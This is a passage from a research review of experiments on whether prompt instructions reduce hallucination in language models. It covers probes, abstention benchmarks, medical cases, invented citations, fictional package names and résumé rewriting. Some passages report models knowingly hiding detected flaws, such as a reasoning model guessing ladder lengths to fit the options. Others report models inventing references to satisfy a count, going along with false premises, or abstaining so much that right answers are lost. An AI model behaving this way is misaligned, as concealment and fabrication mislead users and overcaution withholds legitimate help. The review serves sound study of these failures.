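Abstention on unsolvable problems rose in every model as the prompts became more explicit. Abstention on solvable problems rose much less and stayed low, even when the biased prompt wrongly described the problem as very likely unsolvable. Models relying only on the prompt would have abstained on many solvable problems, so these models must have used information about the problems themselves. Xiros and colleagues used the conditioned prompt only with unsolvable problems, because it names the problem's flaw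 and solvable problems have none. Its effect on abstention for solvable problems is therefore unknown.

They then counted how often each probe's prediction on an unsolvable problem flipped when they replaced the standard prompt with a more explicit one. The table gives the results for four of the models:

| Model | Prompt | Speech only | Knowledge only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | Aware | 34.6% | 6.6% | 2.0% |
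| Gemma 4 31B | Biased | 55.2% | 8.4% | 6.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | Aware | 23.0% | 10.6% | 8.6% |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | Biased | 27.1% | 9.6% | 12.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | Aware | 33.2% | 11.2% | 10.5% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | Biased | 44.1% | 8.2% | 20.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Aware | 18.9% | 17.6% | 7.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Biased | 35.8% | 13.3% | 17.0% |

In Gemma, the aware prompt changed only the speech reading in 34.6% of cases and only the knowledge reading in 6.6%. With the conditioned prompt, the figures were 57.4% and 7.5%. Xiros and colleagues conclude that prompting mainly changes what a model says about solvability and leaves its internal assessment mostly unchanged.

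Xiros and colleagues trained the verbalization probe on the models' own verdicts, so its readings should change whenever a prompt changes the verdict. The large speech figures are therefore less informative than the small change in the knowledge readings. The "knowledge only" column understates that change, however, because it leaves out cases where both readings flipped. Adding those cases gives 8.6% for Gemma under the aware prompt, but 28.2% for Qwen3-4B-Thinking and 30.3% for Llama under the biased prompt. The knowledge probe's training data was also 81% unsolvable, which could have made it predict "unsolvable" more often whatever the prompt, and so flip less often.

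Llama gives the weakest evidence that a prompt can change the reply while the internal assessment stays much the same. Its knowledge probe has an AUROC of only 0.66, and under the aware prompt its rates of speech-only and knowledge-only flips are too close to tell apart statistically. The evidence from Gemma and the Qwen models is stronger.

Three of the seven models write out their reasoning before giving a final response. In Qwen3-4B-Thinking, the aware prompt flipped the speech reading alone in 17.7% of cases during the reasoning and in 33.2% in the final response. The prompt therefore affected the model's stated verdict more than its reasoning.

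Xiros and colleagues also tried to make models abstain directly by steering, which means adding a probe's direction to the hidden states as the model writes. Strong steering made Qwen3-4B-Instruct abandon around 60% to 80% of the solvable problems, up from about 1%. The side effects shrank when they steered only at tokens where the knowledge probe's score was above 0.5, and the model still abstained more on unsolvable problems.

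In Gemma and Llama, steering moved the hidden states as intended but had no measurable effect on abstention. The clearest flip rates therefore come from a model in which nobody has shown that the probes' directions control the reply. *Readable but Not Controllable* (2026) reports a similar failure in medical models, where three ways of steering with hallucination signals didn't reduce hallucination. Wording can evidently change a reply in cases where steering can't, but how it does so is still largely unknown.

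### When the signal is too weak

An instruction can also require a distinction that the model makes badly. Wagner gave Llama 3.1 8B 120 CREPE questions with a false assumption and 120 sound ones. With an ordinary prompt, the model never explicitly challenged a false assumption. When told to point out any false assumption instead of answering, it challenged 74% of the questions with false assumptions, but also 57% of the sound ones. In one case, it denied that Neosporin is an antibiotic. Qwen2.5-7B did worse, challenging 76% of the questions with false assumptions and 78% of the sound ones.

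Here the instruction mostly made the model more willing to object, with little or no improvement in its ability to tell false assumptions from sound questions. Wagner improved the results by using a probe of the model's hidden states to decide which questions should get the instruction. Llama then challenged 42% of the false assumptions and 14% of the sound questions. The share of its challenges aimed at real false assumptions rose from 56% to 75%, but it missed more of those assumptions. The hidden states contained information that the model had not used when given the instruction alone.

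The mathematics prompts probably did better because a contradiction or a missing number is visible in the problem. Spotting a false assumption in a Reddit question usually requires knowledge of the world, and the model's internal signal for it is weaker. Even when a model rightly objects, its correction may be wrong. An automatic check found that Llama correctly challenged only 47% of the false assumptions, though the check may have missed some valid corrections.

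### False memories

Another problem with Goldberg's distinction between retrieving and improvising is that a model can retrieve something false. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, compare two wrong completions. A model with no information about Brenda Johnston may just guess that she was born in Portland. It may also say that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, because its training text often mentions Obama and Chicago together.

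To separate these cases, they gave two small models 12,293 factual prompts and looked at the wrong answers. For each wrong answer, they blocked information about the named subject from reaching the end of the prompt and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. A change larger than the average for correct answers meant that the model had relied heavily on what it associated with the subject. By this test, 16% of Llama 3 8B's errors came from strong false associations.

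Those false associations looked much like correct recall inside the model. A probe distinguished ordinary guesses from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.93, but its AUROC for the false associations was only 0.69. The probability the model assigned to its own answer was no better than chance at detecting them, with an AUROC of 0.49.

Cheang and colleagues also fine-tuned the model to refuse instead of giving wrong answers. After training on guesses, it refused 82% of new prompts of that kind, but also 29.5% of the prompts it had been getting right. After training on false associations, it refused only 33% of new ones. They didn't test prompt instructions, but an instruction that relies on the same internal signal should have the same problem.

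MostAwesomeDude was therefore partly right. The signal mostly indicates whether the model is recalling something, and a false memory can produce it as well as a true one. This matters more for familiar subjects. False associations accounted for 14% of Llama's answers about the subjects with the most Wikipedia readers and 1% of its answers about those with the fewest.

### Knowledge a model has but doesn't use

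A model can also get a question wrong that it can answer correctly under a different prompt. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) separated these errors from errors due to missing knowledge. They had three small models answer each trivia question six times, and counted an answer as known if the model got it right every time and as missing if it never did. For Llama 3.1 8B, 66% of the answers in TriviaQA and 31% in Natural Questions counted as known.

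They then asked the known questions again with new prompts. Ten of these asked for truthfulness, in words such as "Provide responses that are completely accurate and fact-based." For comparison, another prompt contained spelling mistakes and described a weak student who only needed to pass a test and should guess if unsure. The table shows how often the models now got the known questions wrong:

| Model | TriviaQA, truthfulness prompts | TriviaQA, weak-student prompt | Natural Questions, truthfulness prompts | Natural Questions, weak-student prompt |
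|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.0% | 4.2% | 8.2% | 9.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.3% | 6.2% | 11.9% | 13.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 4.9% | 6.4% | 9.7% | 12.3% |

Prompts that asked for truthfulness still led to wrong answers on between 4% and 12% of the known questions. Llama, for example, had named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but changed its answer to the Arctic fox when told to be truthful and "meticulously accurate". The truthfulness prompts did better than the weak-student prompt in every case, but only by 0.2 to 2.6 percentage points.

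The experiment doesn't show that asking for truthfulness caused these errors. Simhi and colleagues selected questions that the models had always answered correctly, so a change of prompt could only make the results worse. The new prompts also contained one worked example instead of three. The models were base models without the fine-tuning that Goldberg's argument relies on, so models trained to follow instructions might respond better.

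Steering gave further evidence that the missed answers were still available inside the models. It corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on known TriviaQA questions, but only 5% to 7% of the errors where the knowledge was missing. Between 9% and 43% of the errors on known questions were also confident, depending on the model, question set and measure of certainty. Simhi and colleagues compared ways of reducing these confident errors and found that prompting worked worst, even in models trained to follow instructions.

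### What an instruction can reach

The best result an instruction can achieve depends on why the model would otherwise be wrong:

| Cause of the error | Internal signal | Best likely result of an instruction |
|---|---|---|
| The supplied passage or problem lacks something essential | Often clear | The model says so |
| The model has no stored answer | Often clear | The model abstains |
| The model has stored a strong false association | Weak, because it resembles correct recall | Little improvement, or abstentions that also remove right answers |
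| The question rests on a false assumption | Weak | More objections, many of them mistaken |
| The model knows the answer but fails to give it | Varies, and some errors are confident | The right answer, or an abstention |

An instruction has much chance of replacing a wrong answer with a right one only when the right one is already in the model's memory, and errors of that kind are relatively rare on trivia questions. By Simhi and colleagues' counts, Llama had no correct answer in memory for 7,356 of the TriviaQA questions. Under the truthfulness prompts, it missed about 840 questions whose answers it did have, or roughly one for every nine it lacked. On Natural Questions, the ratio was about one to eighteen. So if an instruction reduces wrong answers to questions like these, most of the improvement will have to come from abstentions.

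## Does the instruction help when the model has no source to rely on?

Even when a model can answer only from memory, an instruction might help with questions that contain something false or have no answer, because the right response is to object or abstain. Most experiments that give the model an instruction but no source use such questions. Their results range from almost no effect to eliminating nearly all the wrong answers.

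### An invented detail in a medical case

Doctors and patients who consult a chatbot may give it wrong information. To test how models respond, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) gave six models 300 simulated patient cases that physicians had validated, in *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*. Each case contained one invented laboratory test, physical or radiological sign, or medical condition. They counted a response as a hallucination if the model elaborated on the invented detail, for example by explaining a disease that doesn't exist.

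The six models each answered with default settings, with a mitigation prompt added, and with the temperature set to 0, so that the model always chose its most probable token. This produced 5,400 responses. The mitigation prompt lowered the average hallucination rate from 66% to 44%. The rate for GPT-4o, the best of the models, fell from 53% to 23%. The worst, a distilled version of DeepSeek, had a rate above 80% by default, according to Medical Economics (2025).

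Setting the temperature to 0, which makes a model always choose its most probable token, made no significant difference. The mitigation prompt must therefore have done more than make the models choose that token more often, which is one way Goldberg suggested an instruction might work.

The prompt was also quite different from "do not hallucinate". Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds* describes it as a one-line caution "reminding the AI that the information provided might be inaccurate". A patient case normally implies that its findings are real, and the caution removes that implication. Slobodkin and colleagues' hint that a question might be unanswerable worked similarly. The experiment is therefore good evidence that warning a model about its input helps, but weaker evidence that forbidding it to make things up does.

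*New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up with GPT-5, found a much larger effect. By default, GPT-5 adopted or elaborated on the invented detail in 65% of runs, compared with 53% for GPT-4o, but a single mitigation prompt reduced its rate to 7.67%. The prompt was a general caution that didn't identify the invented detail, so GPT-5 must have been able to spot most of the inventions itself, unless the prompt just made it suspicious of everything unusual.

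The published rates can't rule out that second explanation. Every case in the original experiment contained an invented detail, and the score measured only how the model handled it. A model that questioned every unfamiliar test, including real ones, would have scored perfectly. Such excessive suspicion is a realistic worry, because Wagner's instruction to point out false assumptions also made models challenge many sound questions. The published rates also don't show whether the rest of the medical advice became worse or shorter.

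In *When helpfulness backfires*, another medical study, researchers asked five models to write misinformation that made sense only if a drug's brand name and generic name referred to different drugs. The models could match such names almost perfectly. Yet with the basic prompt, which contained no caution, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini complied with all 50 requests, and the most resistant model, Llama3-70B, rejected only 21. Models evidently don't always object to a premise they know is false.

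Allaf and Ozcan (2026), in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, also used no system prompt, so their results are only a baseline. They asked five models 100 questions about orthodontics, 45 of which contained something invented, such as a nonexistent bracket system. Of the 500 responses, 449 (89.8%) contained a hallucination by their broadest definition, but only 65 (13.0%) contained one that they judged could change a patient's treatment. Most of the other hallucinated responses had references that the researchers couldn't verify. An instruction that only reduced unverifiable references could therefore lower the overall rate greatly without making the treatment advice safer.

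### Questions with no answer

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets that mix answerable questions with questions a model should not answer. Some of these have no known answer, such as which country will host the 2050 Olympics. Others rest on a false premise, depend on recent events or personal opinion, leave out necessary information, or are too unclear to interpret. In response to a false-premise question about when George Orwell wrote *The Adventures of Tom Sawyer*, the small model OLMo 7B said that Orwell began it in 1938.

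The main measure was abstention recall, the share of questions calling for abstention on which the model abstained. Averaged over the datasets, it ranged from 43% to 71%. Model size made little difference. Llama 3.1 scored 66% with 8 billion parameters and 68% with 405 billion.

Reasoning training made a much larger difference, in the wrong direction. This training teaches a model to work through a problem at length before it gives a final answer. Two of the reasoning models could be compared with the ordinary models from which developers had made them:

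| Model | Accuracy on answerable questions | Abstention recall |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78% | 66% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill, made from Llama 3.3 70B | 81% | 46% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 75% | 71% |
| s1.1, made from Qwen2.5 32B | 80% | 43% |

Kirichenko and colleagues report that abstention fell by an average of 24%, which, judging by these figures, means 24 percentage points. Both models became worse at recognizing when not to answer, even though their answers improved.

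In one example, the researchers took a problem about a ladder sliding down a wall and deleted everything before the final question, including the ladder's length. s1.1 wrote in its reasoning that the length was missing. It then tried several lengths, looking for one that would fit the multiple-choice options, and gave one of the options as its final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models often detect that a problem is unsolvable without saying so.

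Kirichenko and colleagues then tried a system prompt instructing the model that if there is insufficient evidence for an answer, "don't provide a guess and respond 'I don't know'". The prompt also included an instruction to ask for clarification if a question is nonsensical, underspecified or based on incorrect assumptions. It raised abstention recall in both ordinary and reasoning models, though the researchers plot the gain without stating its size. They found no significant fall in abstention precision, the share of abstentions that were appropriate. But they doubt that a prompt can fix what they see as an underlying inability to reason about uncertainty.

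This prompt describes many of the flaws that the benchmark tests for, so a short instruction like "say so if you do not know" might achieve less. The prompt also gives the model a knowledge cutoff date and several other rules, and the experiment can't show which parts mattered.

The scoring also has weaknesses. A small language model decided whether each response was an abstention, and it was told whether the question called for one. That could have biased its decisions towards the expected label, although it agreed with human annotators on 88% of a sample. The benchmark also sorts questions only into answerable and unanswerable. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) points out that this ignores questions that have an answer but are beyond the tested model's ability, such as a very hard mathematics problem. "I don't know" may be the best response to those, but the benchmark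 counts it as a mistake.

### Current models with an "I don't know" option

The models in *AbstentionBench* are now old. *FinCutBench* (2026) tested newer ones on 1,800 multiple-choice questions about finance from January to September 2026. Each model answered every question three times with four options, and three times with "I don't know" as an additional option. This is about the mildest form of permission to abstain, but its effect was huge:

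| Model | Right, forced to choose | Right, allowed to abstain | Wrong, forced to choose | Wrong, allowed to abstain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.8% | 3.5% | 46.2% | 0.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41.7% | 9.5% | 58.3% | 3.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 38.0% | 18.9% | 62.0% | 17.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 35.6% | 9.8% | 64.4% | 7.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 37.5% | 10.8% | 62.5% | 4.6% |

GPT-6 Astra abstained on 96.4% of the questions and was right on 98.4% of those it answered. The instruction eliminated more than nine in ten of the model's right answers, though it would be one of the most successful interventions tested if judged by precision alone.

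Some of those right answers must have been lucky, since random guessing among four options is right 25% of the time. Based on the table, Astra's abstentions replaced about 50 right answers and 46 wrong ones per 100 questions, assuming it didn't also switch between options, so the answers it gave up were right about 52% of the time. The same calculation gives 37% for Sol and 30% to 32% for the other three. All five models therefore gave up answers that were better than random guesses.

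Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. For Astra, the option is worth adding only if a wrong answer does more than about 1.1 times as much harm as a right one does good. For Terra, the threshold is about 0.4 times. An investor might well prefer an admission of ignorance to an answer that is right half the time, but a researcher making a rough first list might not.

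*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) gives a baseline for eight recent models but does not compare instructions. The researchers asked multiple-choice questions about Arctic science, then replaced the correct option with a wrong one. A model with good judgment would abstain often when the correct option was missing and seldom when it was present.

Abstention rates varied far more between models than between conditions. With the correct option present, GPT-5.6 Terra never abstained, GPT-5.6 Sol abstained on 0.2% of responses, the Gemini models on about 6%, the Claude models on 36% to 49%, and ChatGPT Astra on 63%. Removing the correct option raised abstention by only 5 percentage points on average. The largest increases were 11.1 points for Astra and 10.8 for Claude Fable 5.1, and only these two were statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. High abstention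 in this test mostly reflected a tendency to abstain whether or not the correct option was present, and detecting that it was missing contributed much less.

A model's readiness to abstain also varies with the questions. Sol almost never abstained on the Arctic questions but did so on 87% of the financial ones. The financial questions were designed to find the date at which a model's knowledge ends, so Sol may have treated recent dates as a clear reason to abstain, a cue that a missing option doesn't give. Testing an "I don't know" option on one subject is therefore a poor guide to how the same model will use it on another.

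### Invented references

References are an obvious target for an instruction not to fabricate, because a reader can check whether each one exists, but models still often invent them. In *Accuracy Is Not Enough*, GPT-5 matched or beat senior trainees on an orthopaedics exam but fabricated or misrepresented a third of its references. Some of the faulty references accompanied correct answers with otherwise sound reasoning.

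Language models fabricate more often on less familiar topics. In *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, GPT-4o fabricated 35 of the 176 references it generated for literature reviews. The rate was 6% for major depressive disorder, a familiar topic, and 28% to 29% for binge eating disorder and body dysmorphic disorder. The study did not test an instruction against fabrication.

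*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) came closer to a direct test. Naboulsi asked open models 900 questions on law, science and medicine, varying the prompts but keeping the models the same. A third of the questions were about well-known works, a third were about obscure but real ones, and a third had no correct citation, so any reference a model gave for them was invented.

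Asking for citations sharply raised fabrication in fine-tuned models but lowered it in the three original base models, a difference of 47.8 percentage points between the two effects. A prompt that asked for an answer of similar length without citations had a weaker effect, so longer answers alone don't explain the result. The gap between the two prompts was 28.4 points in a corrected analysis and 12.6 in the one Naboulsi originally planned.

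When a model has only its memory to rely on, demanding citations means asking for exactly the kind of detail it is likely to invent. People often add this demand to a prompt as a safeguard, and it may be one if the model has a source to quote from.

Naboulsi also tried a line that permitted abstention, but the models, which had 8 to 72 billion parameters, still almost never abstained. Naboulsi contrasts this with an experiment by Ren and colleagues, who gave leading 2026 models science problems and prompts that discouraged invalid shortcuts. All of those prompts allowed the model to abstain, and abstention rose from 0% to 27.3%. Naboulsi suggests that the type of model explains the difference. That is plausible, but Ren and colleagues also used more elaborate prompts and a different task, so the comparison can't show which of these factors was responsible.

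Another experiment shows how a model can obey an instruction about references and still invent them. Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026), in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, asked four models to write a paragraph on each of 144 topics, with a reference list and no access to a search tool. Software then looked for each reference in two scholarly databases. None of the prompts told the models not to fabricate. One restricted references to certain years, while another told the model not to claim access to memorized training documents. The results for the two commercial models were:

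| Model | Prompt | Found | Fabricated | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | Basic | 38.1% | 15.7% | 46.2% |
| Claude Sonnet | Restricted years | 11.9% | 34.7% | 53.3% |
| Claude Sonnet | No claim of access | 34.9% | 16.5% | 48.7% |
| GPT-4o | Basic | 23.5% | 28.1% | 48.4% |
| GPT-4o | Restricted years | 1.9% | 45.1% | 52.9% |
| GPT-4o | No claim of access | 17.5% | 31.7% | 50.8% |

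"Unresolved" means the software found only a partial match. The researchers checked 35 of the unresolved references by hand and found that 16 were fabricated and 4 were real.

Both models followed the date restriction, with no more than 1.5% of references outside the permitted years. A model can follow a rule about dates by writing a suitable year, whether or not the article exists. The rule about training documents didn't help either, although it concerned honesty. It changed what the model could say about its knowledge, but the model still had to provide references.

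All three prompts in the table asked for exactly five references, and the models supplied between 4.9 and 5.0 on average. GPT-4o didn't shorten its list even when the software could find almost none of the references it gave. To work here, an instruction not to invent references would have to override the request for five. Asking for fewer may not reduce the share that are invented, since *GhostCite* (2026) asked 13 models for 10, 20 or 30 references and found no consistent relationship between the number requested and the share invented.

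*Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (2026) tested seven models and found that adding any citation to the user's question, real or invented, increased hallucination on average. The researchers didn't test whether a warning would counteract this, as it did for invented medical details.

### Impossible programming requests

Programmers often install packages, which are ready-made pieces of code, from a public registry. If a model invents a package name, an attacker can register that name and upload malicious code for the programmer to install. *Refusing the Impossible* (Dasu, Kundu and Tan, 2026) tested 17 open models on 270 requests that nobody could fulfil. Some named nonexistent packages, while others asked for mathematically impossible algorithms or contained contradictory requirements. Another 91 requests were similar but solvable.

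The models hallucinated on 54% of the impossible requests and refused 31%. On most of the rest, they gave a valid response, for example by correcting a misspelled package name. They wrongly refused only one of 1,547 solvable requests. An instruction not to fabricate could therefore prevent many errors, and almost any wrongful refusals it caused would be new. Dasu and colleagues didn't test such an instruction, so neither effect is known.

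The researchers did vary how they phrased the requests. Presenting a task as routine work, such as an example for internal documentation, produced a hallucination rate 21 points higher than phrasing it as a question. This difference is less certain than it looks, because each request had only one of ten phrasings, so the comparison is between different requests, some much harder than others. The request explained 34% of the variation in outcomes, while the model explained only 15%. The researchers assigned the phrasings pseudo-randomly, which should balance the difficulty on average, but with about 27 requests per phrasing, some imbalance is likely.

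Hallucination rates also depended on why the request was impossible. For requests that broke a mathematical limit or contradicted themselves, the rate fell from 84% in the smallest models to 32% in the largest. For nonexistent packages and features, it fell only from 88% to 61%. A model can work out that two requirements conflict, but "dotenv-vault-lite" is a plausible package name. Of the 17 models, 16 answered as if that package existed, and the largest of them supplied an installation command, configuration options and a security tip.

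Stronger models more often warned that a request might be impossible before writing the code anyway. An instruction might turn such a warning into a refusal. It is much less likely to help when the model doesn't detect a problem with the name, which is usually the case for invented packages. The models caught 86% of misspelled package names but produced code for 94% of correctly spelled fictional ones. Dasu and colleagues recommend looking the name up in the registry, which would catch these errors.

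### Why the effects vary so much

The experiments that changed an instruction or offered a way to abstain had very different results:

| Experiment | What changed | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Omar and colleagues, six models | Warning about the input | Elaboration on invented details down 22 points |
| Omar and colleagues, GPT-5 | Mitigation prompt | Adoption of invented details down 57 points |
| *FinCutBench*, five models | "I don't know" option | Wrong answers down 45 to 58 points, right answers down 19 to 50 |
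| Kirichenko and colleagues | Description of when to abstain | Higher abstention recall, size not stated |
| Naboulsi | Permission to abstain | Almost no abstention |
| Simhi and colleagues, three base models | Request for truthfulness instead of a weak-student role | Wrong answers down 0.2 to 2.6 points |

The results vary partly because some tests had more errors to remove than others. GPT-5 went along with the invented detail in 65% of runs, so a prompt could make a large difference. Simhi and colleagues used only questions whose answers the models knew, so the models made few errors to begin with.

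The experiments also required different things of the models. A model given an invented symptom only has to question that detail, and it can still discuss the rest of the case. Simhi and colleagues' models had to recover the right answer, and a request for truthfulness doesn't provide it. Naboulsi's models had to decline to give a reference, though their fine-tuning may have trained them to produce one.

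Differences between models account for some of the rest. In the medical experiments, the drop was 30 points for GPT-4o and 57 for GPT-5. The *FinCutBench* models all received the same additional option, but Terra answered 36% of the questions and Astra fewer than 4%. Someone who tests an instruction on one model and then upgrades to another can't assume that its benefit or the loss of coverage will stay the same.

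## Does it help when the model writes from a supplied text?

A supplied text makes an anti-fabrication instruction easier to follow because the model can compare each claim with the text instead of having to judge whether its memory is reliable. The instruction can also be more specific, for example by forbidding claims that the text doesn't support.

*Mitigating Fabrication in Multi-Stage LLM Pipelines for Hiring* (Takano, 2026) tested rules of this kind on a model that rewrote résumés. The rules removed most of the unsupported claims, and the model kept nearly everything in the originals. But half of the rewritten résumés still contained at least one claim that the original didn't support.

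### Rewriting a résumé

Some hiring tools use a language model to rewrite a candidate's résumé to suit a job description, write interview questions based on the new résumé, and then comment on the candidate's answers. If the model invents a certificate in the résumé, it will write the interview questions as if the candidate had one.

Takano prepared ten synthetic résumés and two job descriptions for each. One job description shared about 75% of its requirements with the résumé, and the other about 45%. Each also contained a trap, meaning a plausible requirement that the candidate didn't meet. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrote each résumé three times for each job under three conditions, which made 180 runs:

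- In the baseline condition, the model got a typical prompt that neither encouraged nor forbade invention.
- In the rules condition, the same prompt also contained strict factual rules.
- In the review condition, the model got the baseline prompt, and a person then corrected its output.

The rules told the model not to add unsupported facts, strengthen qualified claims (for example, by dropping the word "basic" before a skill), reinterpret experience from one field as experience in another, or hide gaps. Presenting marketing experience as employer-branding strategy, one of the most successful traps, would break the rule against reinterpretation.

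To score the results, Takano listed every claim in each original résumé, along with plausible items the résumé didn't contain. Gemini 3.5 Flash, a model from a different company, compared the rewritten résumés with the originals and these lists, and recorded each unsupported or altered claim as a finding.

| Measure | Baseline | Factual rules | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Findings per résumé | 6.80 | 0.92 | 2.82 |
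| Résumés with at least one finding | 96.7% | 50.0% | 75.0% |
| Source claims retained | 97.6% | 99.2% | 99.4% |
| Fit to the job description (1 to 5) | 4.88 | 4.55 | 4.75 |
| Overall usefulness (1 to 5) | 4.91 | 4.77 | 4.86 |

The rules cut the number of findings by 86%. They lowered the share of affected résumés in 15 of the 20 pairings of a résumé with a job description, and raised it in none. The affected résumés had about 1.8 findings each, down from 7.

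Some kinds of fabrication disappeared. The original résumés had no names or contact details, and the model invented an identity for the candidate in 6 of the 60 baseline runs. With the rules, it never invented one or dropped a qualifier. New claims with no basis in the résumé were the most common fault. They fell from 237 to 40 but still made up most of the remaining faults, even though the rules explicitly prohibited them.

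The 50% figure is less certain than the drop in findings. Takano assessed 20 résumés before seeing the judge's verdicts on them, disagreed with the judge on three, and after resolving those disagreements found that 18 of the verdicts were right. Two of the three disagreements were among the five résumés from the rules condition. Whether a résumé written under the rules counts as clean often depends on one borderline embellishment, whereas a baseline résumé with seven findings would fail even if the judge had got a few of them wrong.

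### What the rules cost

The instruction doesn't appear to have worked by making the model leave things out. The model kept 97.6% of the source claims without the instruction and 99.2% with it. That increase is too small to be statistically reliable, but a large loss would have been easy to see.

This result is much better than the one in *FinCutBench*, where an "I don't know" option eliminated most of GPT-6 Astra's right answers. The difference is probably that everything in the original résumé is supported by definition, so a rule against unsupported claims gives the model no reason to drop any of it. A summary has to leave out most of its source, so a cautious model has more chances to omit something important.

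The only measurable drawback was that fit to the job description fell from 4.88 to 4.55. Part of this drop is no real loss, because the judge scored fit separately from accuracy, so a baseline résumé could score high by inventing qualifications the employer wanted. But the model may also have become too cautious to describe real experience in the employer's terms, which is a legitimate part of tailoring a résumé. The scores can't distinguish between these two explanations.

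The usefulness scores all fall between 4.5 and 5, and nobody compared them with human ratings. They are good evidence that the rules didn't ruin the résumés, but a modest decline in quality could easily go undetected.

### Rules compared with a human reviewer

Takano acted as the reviewer, following a written protocol with a fixed order of checks and a list of the candidate's true claims. Before review, the drafts averaged 6.88 findings each, almost the same as the baseline. Review reduced the average to 2.82, still about three times that of the résumés written under the rules. The difference in the share of affected résumés, 75% against 50%, was not statistically significant.

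The reviewer caught all six invented identities, but only about 55% of the dropped qualifiers and 55% of the new claims that weren't on the list of absent items. Fluent, plausible additions are evidently hard to spot, even for a reviewer with the right answers at hand. The review also added an unsupported claim to one clean draft.

Takano argues that review is still worthwhile because it gives near-certain protection against the worst errors, which no prompt achieved. The evidence for that contrast is weak. The rules also left no invented identities, and six is a small number to judge a reviewer by. A reviewer who missed one in three would still catch all six about 9% of the time. Review and the rules also differed little on the traps. The model claimed to meet the trap requirement in 47% of the drafts before review. That claim remained in 1.8% after review, compared with 5.3% under the rules,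 or one résumé versus three out of 57.

Takano proposes using both methods together but hasn't tested this. The reviewer would have about one error per résumé to find instead of seven, but might not stay as attentive when errors are that rare.

The experiment has other limits. It used one model to write the résumés, which were synthetic and in English. The human review results come from a single reviewer, who also designed the study. The rules went into the prompt together, so the experiment can't show which of them made the difference.

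Takano also ran a newer model, Claude Fable 5, but only with the baseline prompt. It produced at least one unsupported claim in 18 of 20 résumés, with an average of 4.65 findings. It fell for fewer traps than Sonnet 4.6 and invented no identities. The problem persisted in the newer model, but we don't know whether the rules would have reduced it by the same 86%.

### Two studies of missing facts

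Answering a question about a document should be easier than rewriting one, because "the document doesn't include that" is a complete answer. Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about how often models make up an answer instead.

In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) generated a fictional reference work called the Book of Veyra, with entries for 8,780 star systems, guilds and creatures. Because the entries are invented, a model can't answer from memory. Some questions were about details that the entry didn't give. Eliav tested five models with between 2,000 and 512,000 tokens of the book in the prompt, and found no invented answers in 5,760 attempts.

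Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, tested 35 open-weight models on a total of 172 billion tokens. With about 32,000 tokens of documents in the prompt, the best model invented answers to 1.19% of the questions about facts missing from the documents, and the median model to about 25%. With 200,000 tokens, the rates for the 11 models tested ranged from 10.25% (Qwen3 Next 80B) to 69.53% (GLM 4.6). These are each model's lowest rates across four temperatures.

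The study used RIKER, a method introduced a few months earlier in *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (Roig, 2025). RIKER starts with the answers, whereas most tests start with documents and have people or models work out the answers from them. Software fills a database with invented people, companies and contracts, then uses templates to turn the records into leases, sales reports and staff evaluations. It also writes the questions from the database, so it can score the replies without a human or a model as judge.

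RIKER has two kinds of question about missing facts. One asks about a person or company that appears nowhere in the documents, such as the rent on a lease between two nonexistent parties. These names are unused ones from the same pool as the names in the documents, so they look similar. The other asks about an optional item that a particular document lacks, such as the pet deposit in a lease with no pet clause. The correct reply is "Unknown", "N/A" or an equivalent.

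| | Eliav | Roig's 2026 study |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Entries in a fictional reference work | Leases, sales reports and staff evaluations |
| What is missing | A detail of an existing entry | A person or company, or an optional item in a document |
| Models at 200,000 tokens or more | Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash | 11 open-weight models |
| Invented answers at those lengths | 0% | 10% to 70% |

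### Why the results differ

Most of the gap seems to come from differences between the models. *Benchmarking Information Retrieval and LLM Hallucination with RIKER* (Lewis, 2026) includes results for newer models. At 200,000 tokens and with reasoning on, Qwen3.5-397B was right on 99.7% of the questions about missing facts and GPT-5.4 on 99.3%, so both had error rates below 1%, close to what Eliav found. GLM 4.6 was right on only 30.5%, which matches its error rate in Roig's 2026 study, so an easier test probably doesn't fully explain the newer models' scores.

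The 10% floor therefore applies only to the models tested, most of them from 2025 or earlier. Roig excluded the five models with the lowest rates at 32,000 tokens from the 200,000-token test because they didn't natively support that length.

Open weights aren't the cause either. Qwen3.5-397B is an open model, and Eliav found no invented answers from two smaller Qwen models at up to 128,000 tokens. How developers trained each model probably matters more. Being good at finding facts in a source evidently doesn't stop a model from inventing answers when the source lacks them. In Roig's 2026 study, GLM 4.5 Air found 91% of the facts that were in the documents and Llama 3.1 70B found 90%, but GLM invented answers to 3% of the questions about missing facts and Llama to 50%.

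The best RIKER results on questions about missing facts came from models that reason before they answer. In *AbstentionBench*, by contrast, reasoning training made models less likely to abstain. This may be because a model with a document can use its reasoning to search the text, while one without a document can only guess. But Lewis doesn't report a direct comparison of answers with and without reasoning on these questions, so the strong results may be due more to other differences between the models that offer reasoning and those that don't.

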